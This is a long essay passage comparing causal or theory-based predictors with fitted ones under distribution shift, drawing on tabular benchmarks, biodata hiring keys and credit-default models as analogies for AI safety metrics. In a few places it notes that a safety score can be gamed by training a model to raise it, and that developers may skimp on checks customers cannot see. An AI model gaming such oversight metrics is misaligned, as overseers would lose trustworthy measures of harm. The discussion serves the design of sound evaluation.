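The theory doesn't settle how often real shifts favour causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection of data tables that each contain several natural groups, or domains. A model learns from some domains and predicts in another. One task is to predict who has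 a high income in New England after learning from the rest of the United States. Another is to predict unemployment among people without a high-school diploma after learning from people with more education.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task by reading the research literature and, for intensive care, asking a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature. The broader "arguably causal" set added features that may both influence the target and respond to it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. Another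 six, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, meaning they are consequences of the target.

The main results come from about 42,000 models, trained with standard methods and methods designed for robustness. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, up to error bars. Models that used the arguably causal features did better than those that used only the strictly causal ones, also in all 16 tasks.

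A model can have lower accuracy but lose less of it in a new domain, and causal features should provide this stability. Nastl and Hardt therefore also measured the shift gap, the difference between accuracy in the new domain and in the old one. In 7 tasks, models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop than models with causal features. Models with causal features did better in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and they did so by predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

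The strictly causal models had very few features to use. In the two intensive-care tasks they had 5 of 7,491, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the more common answer. So it's hard to tell whether they lost because causes predict poorly or because so many causes were missing. The broader set is a fairer test. In 15 tasks, models using it had a shift gap indistinguishable from that of models using all the features, so leaving out the non-causes did not make the models more stable.

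Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reran part of the comparison in *When Shift Happens*. With XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set in new domains. These averages come from random settings of each method, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs, which may explain why the two papers' results differ.

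The five tasks with anti-causal features, which are consequences of the target, most resemble the three-variable example. By themselves, these features predicted no better than a constant guess inside the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside them. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. The symptom in the example is also most useful in combination with the cause, because the difference between them carries information about e.

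Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they knew the causes. They trained on 1,000 cases, then shifted one kind of variable at a time by 0 to 10 standard deviations of the noise. Using all the features generally worked best. The causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected nothing but the target's consequences. This agrees with the threshold of 1.41, below which the displaced symptom still helps.

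Other ways of finding causes did not change the result. Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that try to learn causal relations during training on the eight tasks where these could be used, and none beat standard models with the arguably causal features on any task. Algorithms that look for causes in the data usually found none, and one returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, and hardly any beat the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause, but its distribution differs a lot between schools.

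### What the result says about the theory

Nastl and Hardt think the theory's mathematics is right, but that data like theirs are unlikely to meet its assumptions. Causal effects themselves vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California. Nastl and Hardt think it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed.

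They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If two domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best possible classifier in one is also the best in the other. With few features and plenty of data, standard methods get close to that classifier. The income task has more than a million people in its training domains. The makers of a safety metric may have only a dozen past models, too few to expect a learning algorithm to find good weights for 50 features. Leaving out the features that have no causal explanation could help them simply by reducing the number of weights.

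The study is also only a partial test of mechanistic metrics, because every predictor in it was fitted. Even when people chose the features, an algorithm chose the weights, and nobody calculated a risk from separately measured steps.

The study's results are weak evidence about shifts caused by Goodhart's law. Its domains differ in region, schooling, insurance and the like, and it did not include people who changed their answers to get a better score, a problem lenders know well from credit scoring.

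In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of distribution-shift benchmarks. On many of them, standard training does best, and models that are more accurate in the old domain are also more accurate in the new one. They argue this happens because the benchmarks contain no harmful shift in spurious correlations, unstable statistical shortcuts that a model can exploit. A benchmark without such shifts can't show whether a method resists them.

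Average accuracy can also hide coherent groups of cases for which better accuracy in the old domain no longer goes with better accuracy in the new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such groups within widely used benchmarks in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method searched specifically for these groups, so the result doesn't tell us how often a user would meet one. But a safety metric that works on average and fails for one type of attack may be a bad metric if attackers can choose the type.

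### Where causal restrictions have helped

The expected advantage does appear under the right kind of shift. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a study that predicts lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Lung volume is a common effect of other variables, and including it distorts the estimated effect of smoking. They trained the models on observational data, then tested them on a randomised trial in which lung volume no longer varied with smoking. Models with all three features predicted better on data like the training data, but models with only smoking and diet predicted better in the trial. Pichler and Hartig knew the true causes because they wrote the simulation, so the result confirms the theory more than it shows how common such cases are.

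*CAFE* (2026) presents a method that uses an approximate causal structure to construct new features from a dataset. Under artificial shifts that kept the mechanism intact, the method's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based methods. It also kept 91.4–95.2% of its performance when moved between US states or from 2014 to 2018, on census data similar to some of Nastl and Hardt's. In two of these three real shifts, one of the correlation-based methods did worse than using the raw features. *CAFE* favors causal structure without excluding everything else, which may be why it avoids the losses that Nastl and Hardt found.

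The largest real test is *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), which used data on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury and two related blood values. It gives the link between vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mortality as an example of an unstable relation. Patients on vasopressors die more often because doctors give the drugs to very ill patients. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be the same in every hospital, but their link with mortality depends on when doctors prescribe them.

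Anchor regression, and a version of it built on decision trees, improved predictions for unfamiliar hospitals. The gains were largest for the most dissimilar hospitals, including a children's hospital in China held out of the training data, as one would expect if robustness helps mainly under large shifts. The value of robustness also depended on how much local data a hospital had. With very little, the hospital should use the outside model as it is. With more, it should refit that model, and with enough local data it gains nothing from the outside data. For a safety metric, this suggests that a robust score matters most before a new model's outcomes are available.

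An earlier study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), found less benefit from methods of this general kind. It added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test data. The methods clearly beat standard training only when the spurious correlation was so extreme that the standard model relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained without the spurious correlation.

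Nastl and Hardt themselves point to a medical case in which causal thinking could have prevented a serious mistake. In the 1990s, researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients with a low enough risk of death to be treated at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than other patients in the data because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The model's score for them was correct as long as hospitals kept doing this. If doctors had used the score to send asthmatic patients home, those patients would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

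### Hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues suggest that using all the features won because of hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that influence both the features and the outcome. If the distribution of a hidden confounder differs between domains, the relation between the measured features and the outcome differs too, even if every causal mechanism is the same. In the food stamps task, for instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes changes in this relation as common in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas in image recognition the inputs usually change but the correct labels don't.

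The measurements support this explanation less well than Reddy and colleagues suggest. They estimated how much information the domain gives about the outcome once the features are known, which should be zero if the relation between features and outcome is stable. For seven of eight tasks they report values around 2, but the outcome is yes or no, so the largest possible value is 1 bit. These figures also conflict with their other estimates. The shift in the features plus the shift in the outcome given the features should equal the shift in the outcome plus the shift in the features given the outcome. For food stamps, the first sum is 2.23 and the second is 0.16. If the other three estimates are right, the relation between features and outcome shifts by about 0.05 in that task and by between 0.02 and 0.42 across all eight, which would still be a change, but a much smaller one than reported.

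The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those numbers. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every domain, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards because domains with higher values of the feature have lower values of the hidden confounder. Methods that look for a single relation valid in all domains also got the direction wrong. Giving the model information about each domain, such as the feature's average there, recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy, a variable that the hidden confounder influences, reduced the error further.

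A proxy serves the same purpose here as the symptom Z in the three-variable example, which provided information about the new cause m that X did not. A proxy may have no effect on the outcome, so a forecaster who used only causes would discard it. Reddy and colleagues caution that no finite set of proxies can fully compensate for what is hidden. Goodhart's law applies to proxies too, so for AI models, failures on a published set of prompts are a worse proxy than failures on prompts that developers have never seen.

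## Personality and life-history tests scored by outcome or by theory

In Nastl and Hardt's study, an algorithm set the weights even when people had chosen the features. Psychologists who design hiring tests have spent decades comparing fitted scores with scores people derived from a theory. Many of these tests use biodata (biographical data), which are multiple-choice questions about someone's schooling, jobs, hobbies and habits. Few answers are right or wrong in themselves, so the test's maker needs a key, a rule that assigns points to each answer.

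Researchers judge a scoring key by its validity, which in this literature usually means the correlation between people's scores and an outcome such as grades or a supervisor's rating. Cross-validity is the same correlation among people outside the sample used to fit the key, and shrinkage is the drop from validity to cross-validity. A theory-based key only partly corresponds to a mechanistic safety metric, because the theory names traits that should lead to good work, but nobody calculates the quality of the work from measurements of the steps that produce it.

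### How to build each kind of key

Empirical keying fits the key to outcomes. One common version, the vertical-percent method, works like this:

1. Give the questionnaire to a large group and record how well each person does.
2. Pick out the top third and the bottom third of performers.
3. For each possible answer, compare the percentage of high performers who chose it with the percentage of low performers who did.
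4. Give the answer +1 if high performers chose it at least 5 percentage points more often, −1 if low performers did, and 0 otherwise.
5. Add up the points, and check how well the totals predict the outcome in people outside the original group.

If 30% of the best performers and 22% of the worst had a part-time job at school, a test-taker who had one earns a point, whatever the reason for the difference. The final check is essential because some of the hundreds of possible answers will separate the two groups by chance.

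The best-known test of this kind is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of several hundred true-or-false statements that Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley published in 1943. They compared the answers of psychiatric patients who shared a diagnosis with those of people without a psychiatric diagnosis, mostly visitors to the University of Minnesota's hospitals, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently, regardless of content. For instance, denying that one sometimes teases animals counted towards the depression scale. The comparison group, drawn mostly from white, rural Minnesota in the 1930s, became dated. For a 1989 revision, researchers used a new national sample to update what counted as an average score, but they left the original clinical scales largely intact and didn't refit them to new patients.

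Rational scaling starts from a theory. The test maker decides which constructs should produce the outcome, defines each one, writes or selects questions that reflect it, and chooses in advance which answers score high. If the outcome is good grades, the constructs might include work ethic and verbal skill. This is close to Cronbach and Meehl's view that a test needs a theory connecting its construct to observable things.

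Supporters of rational scaling argue that traits such as work ethic are stable, so questions that reflect them should keep predicting when circumstances change. An empirical key may instead reflect chance patterns in one sample, and its users often can't tell why an answer earns a point. Supporters of empirical keying reply that data can reveal useful links nobody would have guessed. Theory also tends to assign each question to one trait, although real behaviour has many causes. Mael and Hirsch (1993), in *Rainforest Empiricism and Quasi-Rationality*, give the example of having been class president. A rational key might count this as dominance, but it could equally reflect charm or good grades.

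### Theory as a filter on questions

Reiter-Palmon and Connelly (2000), in *Item Selection Counts*, separated the choice of questions from the choice of scoring key. They used data on 1,969 first-year students at a large American university, who answered 389 life-history questions at orientation. Three psychologists defined traits that should help with college grades and picked 71 questions that reflected them. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly then built rational scales from these 71 questions, and empirical keys from the same 71 and from 71 questions chosen at random. They used 1,316 students to build the scores and the other 653 to test them, with grades from four years later as the outcome. The rational scores were also partly fitted, because a regression set the weight of each scale.

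Among the 653, empirical keys built from the theory-based questions beat those built from random questions by 0.32 with one keying method and 0.22 with another, and beat the rational scales by about 0.10. So theory helped in choosing the candidate questions, but the data were a better guide than theory to which of them to count.

The difference of 0.22 comes from the vertical-percent method. The theory-based key led by only 0.08 in the fitting sample, so the key from random questions lost 0.14 more than the theory-based key when it was applied to new students. A rough calculation suggests that this happened because the method kept some answers that were related to grades only by chance. If 20% of students choose an answer unrelated to grades, the gap between the top and bottom thirds has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so about 6% of such answers would pass the 5-point test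 by chance. The other method kept questions whose correlation with grades was at least 0.10 in either direction. With 1,316 students, an irrelevant question has only about a 0.03% chance of passing that test, and under this method the key from random questions lost no more than the theory-based one.

With 100 students, about a third of irrelevant questions would pass the same test. With only a dozen past AI models, about five of 50 irrelevant safety tests would by chance correlate with harm at 0.5 or more in either direction.

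But the 0.32 probably overstates how much theory contributed to predicting grades. Nine of the 71 theory-based questions asked about grades in particular high-school courses, and a scale of those nine correlated 0.53 with college grades. Expecting past grades to predict future grades takes little psychological theory. A random draw of 71 questions would contain one or two of the nine on average. When Reiter-Palmon and Connelly predicted high-school grades instead, they left these nine questions out of the theory-based set, and empirical keys from random questions did about as well as the rational scales. Empirical keys from theory-based questions still did better than both, but keys drawn from all 389 questions did best.

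Reiter-Palmon and Connelly take the result for college grades as a sign that theory protects a score from decay over time. Their design can't show this, because both groups of students came from one cohort at one university, and the fitting sample also had a four-year gap between answers and grades. The comparison tests for overfitting, and a metric that passes it may still fail when the population changes.

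### Which kind predicts better

Other comparisons favour empirical keys or find little difference. *Biodata* (van Rijn, 1992), a review for public employers, reports a 1982 study by Terry Mitchell and Richard Klimoski in which an empirical key predicted better than a rational one even after substantial shrinkage. Leaetta Hough and Cheryl Paullin summarised 21 studies in 1994 and found no difference in median validity between the approaches. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly point out that this summary did not compare cross-validities, where an empirical key's validity should drop most, and did not state how many studies used life-history questions.

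Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. Farmer's *Characteristics of biodata keys as a function of scaling method* used surveys of air traffic control students from 1988 to 1990. It compared an empirical key with two methods that look for patterns in the answers: factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, and a form of item response theory. With 1,000 students or more, the methods hardly differed in shrinkage or cross-validity. In smaller samples, down to 100 students, the empirical key lost more validity than the factor-analytic one. None of the three scores was a rational scale, so the study doesn't show whether a scale based on theory would have done better.

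The most extensive comparison is *Meta-Analysis of Biodata in Employment Settings* (Speer, Tenbrink and colleagues, 2022), which covers 180 samples. It estimates a validity of 0.44 for overall scores with empirical keys and 0.24 for those with rational keys. Squared, these figures mean that the scores account for about 19% and 6% of the variation in the outcome. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared scores with ratings of the matching part of the job, as one might compare a leadership scale with ratings of leadership. Overall performance mixes many things, and an empirical key can pick up any of them, so a measure of one trait gets a fairer test when the outcome is equally specific.

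### New people, employers and years

Mael and Hirsch studied something closer to a real shift, using two successive classes at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The first class arrived in July 1990, before the Gulf War, and the second after it. Cadets answered 73 questions about their past behaviour, and Mael and Hirsch fitted a separate scoring key to each of four leadership ratings.

Mael and Hirsch used judgement to restrain the fitting. They called this approach "rainforest empiricism", in contrast to the "dustbowl empiricism" that critics complain about. If cadets who had played chess for three years at school had lower ratings than those who had played for two or four, a purely empirical key would give three years fewer points. Mael and Hirsch would treat the dip as a quirk of the sample and give one, two and three years the same value. They also merged or neutralised answers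 that fewer than 10% of cadets chose.

For the first check, they fitted keys on two-thirds of the 1990 class and tested them on the remaining third, rotating which third they held out. They then fitted keys on the whole class and applied them to the next class.

| Leadership rating | Fitting data, 1990 class | Held-out third, 1990 class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
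| Autumn term | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Spring term | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Field training | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

On average, the correlation was 0.39 in the fitting data, about 0.28 in the rest of the class and 0.20 in the next class. The fall from 0.39 to 0.28 is overfitting, and the further fall to 0.20 reflects whatever differed between the classes. Part of that second fall may be due to missing data, which forced Mael and Hirsch to drop eight questions for the second class. Still, ordinary cross-validation would not have shown a developer that the key for field training was about to lose half its remaining correlation, and it would have underestimated the correlation for the spring term.

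Mael and Hirsch also built scores without using the leadership ratings. They fitted the life-history answers to five scales of an existing personality test, including dominance and energy, and then used the resulting scores to predict leadership. Only one of the 20 correlations (five scores by four ratings) was significantly lower in the second class. But in that class, the keys fitted to leadership ratings improved predictions from the academy's own admissions score more than the personality-based scores did for three of the four ratings, and tied on the other.

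The evidence that scoring keys can predict well outside the group they were fitted to comes mainly from large employers. *Biographical Data in Employment Selection* (Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues, 1990) describes a test for first-line supervisors that began with 128 questions, each based on a hypothesis about the job. In the first round, its developers kept a question only if it predicted performance ratings in at least four of six analyses and they could explain why. They repeated this with more groups of employers, about 10,000 supervisors in all, and kept the 41 questions that predicted ratings in every group.

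Rothstein and colleagues then applied this key, unchanged, to about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organisations. After correction for unreliable ratings, the average validity was 0.36 for ratings of ability and 0.34 for ratings of how well people did their duties. For ability, they estimate that the key's validity would be at least 0.26 in 90% of organisations. This is good evidence against the old belief that an empirical key works only for the employer that built it. The evidence that the key stays valid over time is weaker. The data run from 1974 to 1985, but they describe them as indirect evidence of stability because they did not compare the key's validity from year to year.

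Requiring each question to work for several employers may not be necessary, though it seems a sensible way to find stable links. Carlson, Scullen and colleagues (1999), in *Generalizable Biographical Data Validity Can Be Achieved Without Multi-Organizational Development and Keying*, studied a test for managers that came from a research programme at a single company, Standard Oil of New Jersey. Its score predicted how fast 7,334 managers had risen in 24 other organisations, with an estimated average validity of 0.53 and little variation between employers. For both this test and the supervisors' test, developers had to be able to explain each scored answer in terms of behaviour or the job. Neither study included a key built without that rule, so they can't show how much it helped.

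Another weakness of both studies is that the people tested already had the jobs, so their success may have caused some of their answers. One question for supervisors was how much recognition they usually received for their accomplishments. People who do well get more recognition, which would make the answer a symptom in the sense of the three-variable example. Rothstein and colleagues found a validity of 0.30 for ability ratings even among supervisors with one month's experience, which counts against this worry, but that group had only 51 people.

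The Standard Oil test battery was less accurate in a follow-up, but still useful. *Predictive validity of a management aptitude test battery* reports that the original weights had given correlations in the mid 0.50s when researchers measured scores and success at the same time, but gave correlations in the upper 0.30s in the follow-up. New weights raised this to the upper 0.40s, though they were fitted to the follow-up data and would probably do less well on other data. When the researchers derived new keys for individual answers, most agreed with the old ones, but a few answers were now scored in the opposite direction.

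Van Rijn reports two more extreme cases, a biodata key whose validity fell from 0.74 to 0.07 in five years and another questionnaire that still worked after 38. The researcher who studied the second said it lasted because its owners kept the questions up to date, kept the key secret and had built it on a very large sample. Without maintenance, it might not have lasted as long. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly cite advice to re-evaluate keys every five to ten years. Their example is a question about how often students use a computer, which could relate to grades very differently from one decade to the next.

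Some of this change may be predictable. Siver, Speer and Christiansen (2019), in *Applying theory to the black box*, propose that the content of the questions, the demands of the job and the chosen outcome together determine what an empirical key measures. In two field studies, a key's correlations with other tests varied as they expected with how closely the new setting resembled the one where the key was built. If this holds generally, a theory of the setting can help people decide where to trust a fitted score, even one built without theory.

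### Faking

Job applicants have a reason to manipulate their scores, so hiring tests are a natural example of adversarial Goodhart. A theory-based question may be easier to fake because its purpose is obvious. An applicant can guess that "strongly agree" is the right response to a statement about working hard. An empirical key is harder to guess, since it may give the most points to a moderate answer or one with no visible connection to the job. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly mention easier faking as a possible drawback of theory-based questions but did not test it.

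In *The Effects of Empirical Keying of Personality Measures on Faking*, Cucina, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2018) tested 162 students. Half answered a personality test honestly, and half answered as if applying to a college they wanted to attend. With the usual rational key, the two groups' scores differed by at least half a standard deviation on all five personality traits. With empirical keys, fitted earlier to other students' grades, many of the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations. Nine of the 15 comparisons showed no significant difference, although with 81 students in each group, the study could have missed a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. The empirical keys protected less against faking on conscientiousness, perhaps because students can easily tell which answers a college wants.

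The experiment measured how far scores moved, but not whether they still predicted grades. Cucina and colleagues come closer to answering this question with 854 federal law enforcement officers who had taken a personality test as real applicants. The rational key had an average correlation of about zero with later performance, while three purely empirical methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.17 on people outside the fitting sample. None of the keys predicted supervisors' ratings, so the empirical methods' advantage came from training grades and a written work test. The comparison is also a little unfair to the rational key, because the scales were designed to predict misconduct.

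The officers' empirical keys were fitted to applicants' answers, which already included any faking. The students' keys were fitted to honest answers, but the researchers had no outcomes for the students who faked. So neither study tests the most important case for a safety metric, where a score is fitted before people have a reason to manipulate it and relied on once they do.

Another defence is to ask about facts that someone could check. The West Point questions were mostly of this kind, such as whether a cadet had captained a sports team. Mael and Hirsch correlated each score with a tendency to give flattering answers. The correlation was 0.39 for the personality test's scale of attitudes to work, 0.24 for the version made from life-history questions, and between 0.01 and 0.13 for the keys fitted to leadership ratings. *Dimensions of biodata items and their relationships to item validity*,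 a study of 528 clerical workers, found that questions with verifiable answers tended to be somewhat better predictors.

For AI models, checkable facts are probably a better defence against gaming than an obscure scoring key. An applicant has to guess which answers earn points, but a developer who can compute a safety score can train a model to raise it without knowing why any answer counts. This training works as well on hidden scoring rules as on obvious ones.

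## Default prediction: fitted credit scores and models of insolvency

Default prediction in finance is a closer parallel to a mechanistic safety metric than theory-based hiring tests are. Since the 1970s, economists have had both fitted scores for the risk that a company fails and a formula that derives this risk from the company's assets and debts. They can apply both to the same companies, and enough companies fail each year to show which predicts better. Mortgage lenders and their investors relied on similar fitted models, which made large errors before the 2008 financial crisis.

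### The Z-score

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published the best-known fitted score in 1968. Altman took 66 American manufacturers, half of which had gone bankrupt, tried 22 financial ratios, and kept the five that together best separated the two groups:

Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

Four of the ratios divide an amount by total assets: working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) in X₁, retained earnings in X₂, earnings before interest and taxes in X₃, and sales in X₅. The remaining ratio, X₄, is the market value of the company's shares divided by its total liabilities. A score below 1.81 signals likely bankruptcy, a score above 2.99 signals safety, and scores in between are inconclusive.

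A company whose shares are worth $43 million and which owes $100 million has an X₄ of 0.43. If its other ratios are 0.10, 0.20, 0.08 and 1.0, Z is 1.92, near the bottom of the grey area. More than half of that score comes from the ratio of sales to assets. A supermarket sells far more per dollar of assets than a power company, whether or not it is safer, so the weight on sales makes little sense outside manufacturing. Altman later dropped sales from a version for other industries.

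*Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (Altman, 2000) reports that the Z-score still identified 80–90% of failing companies a year ahead in tests up to 1999, but that by then 15–20% of all companies scored below 1.81. Most of those companies did not fail, so a low score had become much weaker evidence that a company would fail.

### Merton's model

In 1974 the economist Robert Merton proposed a mechanism. A company has assets worth V and must repay a debt F at time T. If the assets are worth less than F on that day, the company defaults and the shareholders get nothing. Otherwise they pay the debt and keep the rest. The number of standard deviations between the expected outcome and default is called the distance to default:

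DD = [ln(V/F) + (μ − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here μ is the expected growth rate of the assets and σ is their volatility, the standard deviation of their yearly growth. If growth follows a normal distribution, the probability of default is N(−DD), where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

Nobody can observe V or σ directly, because a company's debts and assets mostly don't trade on a market. Its shares do, and under Merton's assumptions they are a call option on the assets, the right to buy them for F. The standard formula for option prices then gives two equations with two unknowns:

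E = V·N(d₁) − F·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

σ_E = (V/E)·N(d₁)·σ

E is the value of the shares, σ_E is their volatility and r is the risk-free interest rate. The term d₁ is [ln(V/F) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ is d₁ − σ√T.

Suppose the $100 million debt of the company above is due in a year, its shares have a volatility of 63%, and r is 3%. Solving the equations gives assets of about $140 million with a volatility of 20%. If the assets should grow by 5%, the distance to default is

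(0.336 + 0.05 − 0.02) / 0.2 = 1.83

and the probability of default is 3.3%. If the assets fell to $120 million, it would be 14%. None of this uses data on past bankruptcies, so the formula can give a probability for a kind of company that has never failed before.

### Tests on the same companies

*Assessing the Probability of Bankruptcy* (Hillegeist, Keating and colleagues, 2004) compared a probability based on Merton's model with the Z-score and with James Ohlson's O-Score (1980), which was fitted to bankruptcies. The Merton-type probability carried significantly more information about which companies would go bankrupt, even after the researchers updated the two scores' weights, so the age of the original weights doesn't explain the result.

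Any advantage Merton's model has over the Z-score might come from its inputs. The Z-score relies mostly on company accounts, which describe the past, whereas Merton's model uses share prices, which reflect what investors expect. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the benefit of the mechanism from the benefit of better data.

Fitted models can also use share prices. Shumway (2001), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately*, fitted a model to data from every year in which a company was at risk of failing, instead of one observation per company. About half of the accounting ratios in earlier models were not significant predictors. A model that combined accounting ratios with market data, such as past share returns, forecast bankruptcy out of sample more accurately than the alternatives.

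Bharath and Shumway (2006), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model*, tested the mechanism more directly, using data on American companies from 1980 to 2003, including 1,449 defaults. They built a "naive" version that keeps the formula for the distance to default but skips the two equations. It estimates V by adding the value of the shares to the debt, uses the past year's share return as μ, and gets σ from a rule of thumb. They ranked companies by risk each quarter and measured what percentage of defaults came from the riskiest tenth. Merton's model placed 64.9% of defaults in that tenth, and the naive version placed 65.8%. Ranking companies by profits relative to assets captured 46.8%.

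For the years from 1991 onwards, Bharath and Shumway could also test models fitted to earlier defaults. A fitted model that combined the naive probability with share returns, profits and other variables put 76.8% of defaults in the riskiest tenth, compared with 68.8% for Merton's model alone. Adding Merton's probability to the fitted model raised the share only to 77.1%. Merton's probability was therefore not sufficient for predicting default, and it added very little once the naive probability was included.

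The theory did contribute something, however. The published version of *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* (Bharath and Shumway, 2008) reports that the naive predictor also did slightly better than a fitted model with the same inputs. The useful part of Merton's model seems to be the way it combines debt, value and volatility. Solving for the exact value of the assets matters much less.

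These tests mainly measure how well a model ranks companies by risk. For the example company, with a share return of 5%, the naive formula gives a default probability of about 15%, more than four times Merton's 3.3%. Sorting companies into tenths doesn't show which figure is closer to the true rate. Moody's, the credit-rating company, sells a version of Merton's model that addresses this by fitting the last step, the conversion of a distance to default into a probability, to historical data.

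Later data on American companies, from 1980 to 2010, include the 2008 crisis. Moody's version gave the best forecasts over the whole period, closely followed by a fitted model that combined market and accounting data. But most of those years were not crisis years, so the result shows little about how either kind of model performed during the crisis. *Bankruptcy Prediction Models and the Cost of Debt* judges four models by how well they explain companies' borrowing costs. A fitted model with market data came first and Merton's model second. The Z-score and O-Score were "highly ineffective". Borrowing costs reflect lenders' opinions as well as actual risk, but the ranking matches the other American tests. Using market prices seems to matter more than whether a model is fitted or structural.

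### When lenders stopped keeping their loans

None of these comparisons isolates a change in behaviour. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies such a change in the market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records. The share of these loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice called securitization, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% by 2006.

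A lender who keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower is about to lose their job or whether the valuation of the house is inflated. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because an outsider can't verify it. Investors who buy loans see only hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They pay the same for two loans that match on these measures, so a lender who plans to sell gains little by investigating further.

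Interest rates suggest that lenders did stop. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006, so anything else the lender might have learned could explain less of it.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 268,000 loans from 1997–2000, when lenders still kept most of their loans. They then used the same weights to predict which later loans would default within two years.

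| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 |

The predicted rate halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because average credit scores rose, but the actual rate fell only slightly. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used models fitted to loans from 1997 onwards to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000 whose borrowers had provided little documentation. The errors were only about one percentage point and not significantly different from zero.

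The errors were largest where soft information should matter most. Among loans from 2006, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger. Even with a model refitted each year, the error for 2006 was 20.1 percentage points for loans with little documentation and 9.8 percentage points for loans with full documentation. In 2001 and 2002, the errors for the two groups did not differ significantly.

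Refitting reduced the overall error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points, which was still too high. A forecaster at the time would have done worse, because the refitted model used two years of repayment data on 2005 loans, which were not available until 2007.

Falling house prices are another possible explanation for the error. Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. It hardly changed for loans from 2001 to 2004, as expected, because national prices didn't fall during those loans' first two years.

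A general fall in mortgage rates may also explain part of the earlier errors. In the model, a high interest rate is a sign of a risky borrower. Rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003, which by the model's weights would cut the predicted odds of default by over a third. Lower payments do make default less likely, but probably not by that much. If the model does overstate the effect, this is partly a case of the displaced symptom from the three-variable example. The gap between loans with little and full documentation is better evidence for the loss of soft information, because general interest rates fell for both groups.

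The later version of the paper, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), emphasises that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the variables they reported to investors, even if unreported ones looked bad. An AI developer whose customers see only benchmark scores has a similar incentive to keep its scores high but spend less on checks that customers can't see. If it does, a metric fitted when developers still made those checks would underestimate harm.

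### Failure without securitization

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main explanation. Using millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, they fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults among loans from each of the other years. A model fitted to 2006 loans for house purchases predicted 37% too few defaults among the 2007 loans, and one fitted to 2007 loans predicted 363% too many for 2015.

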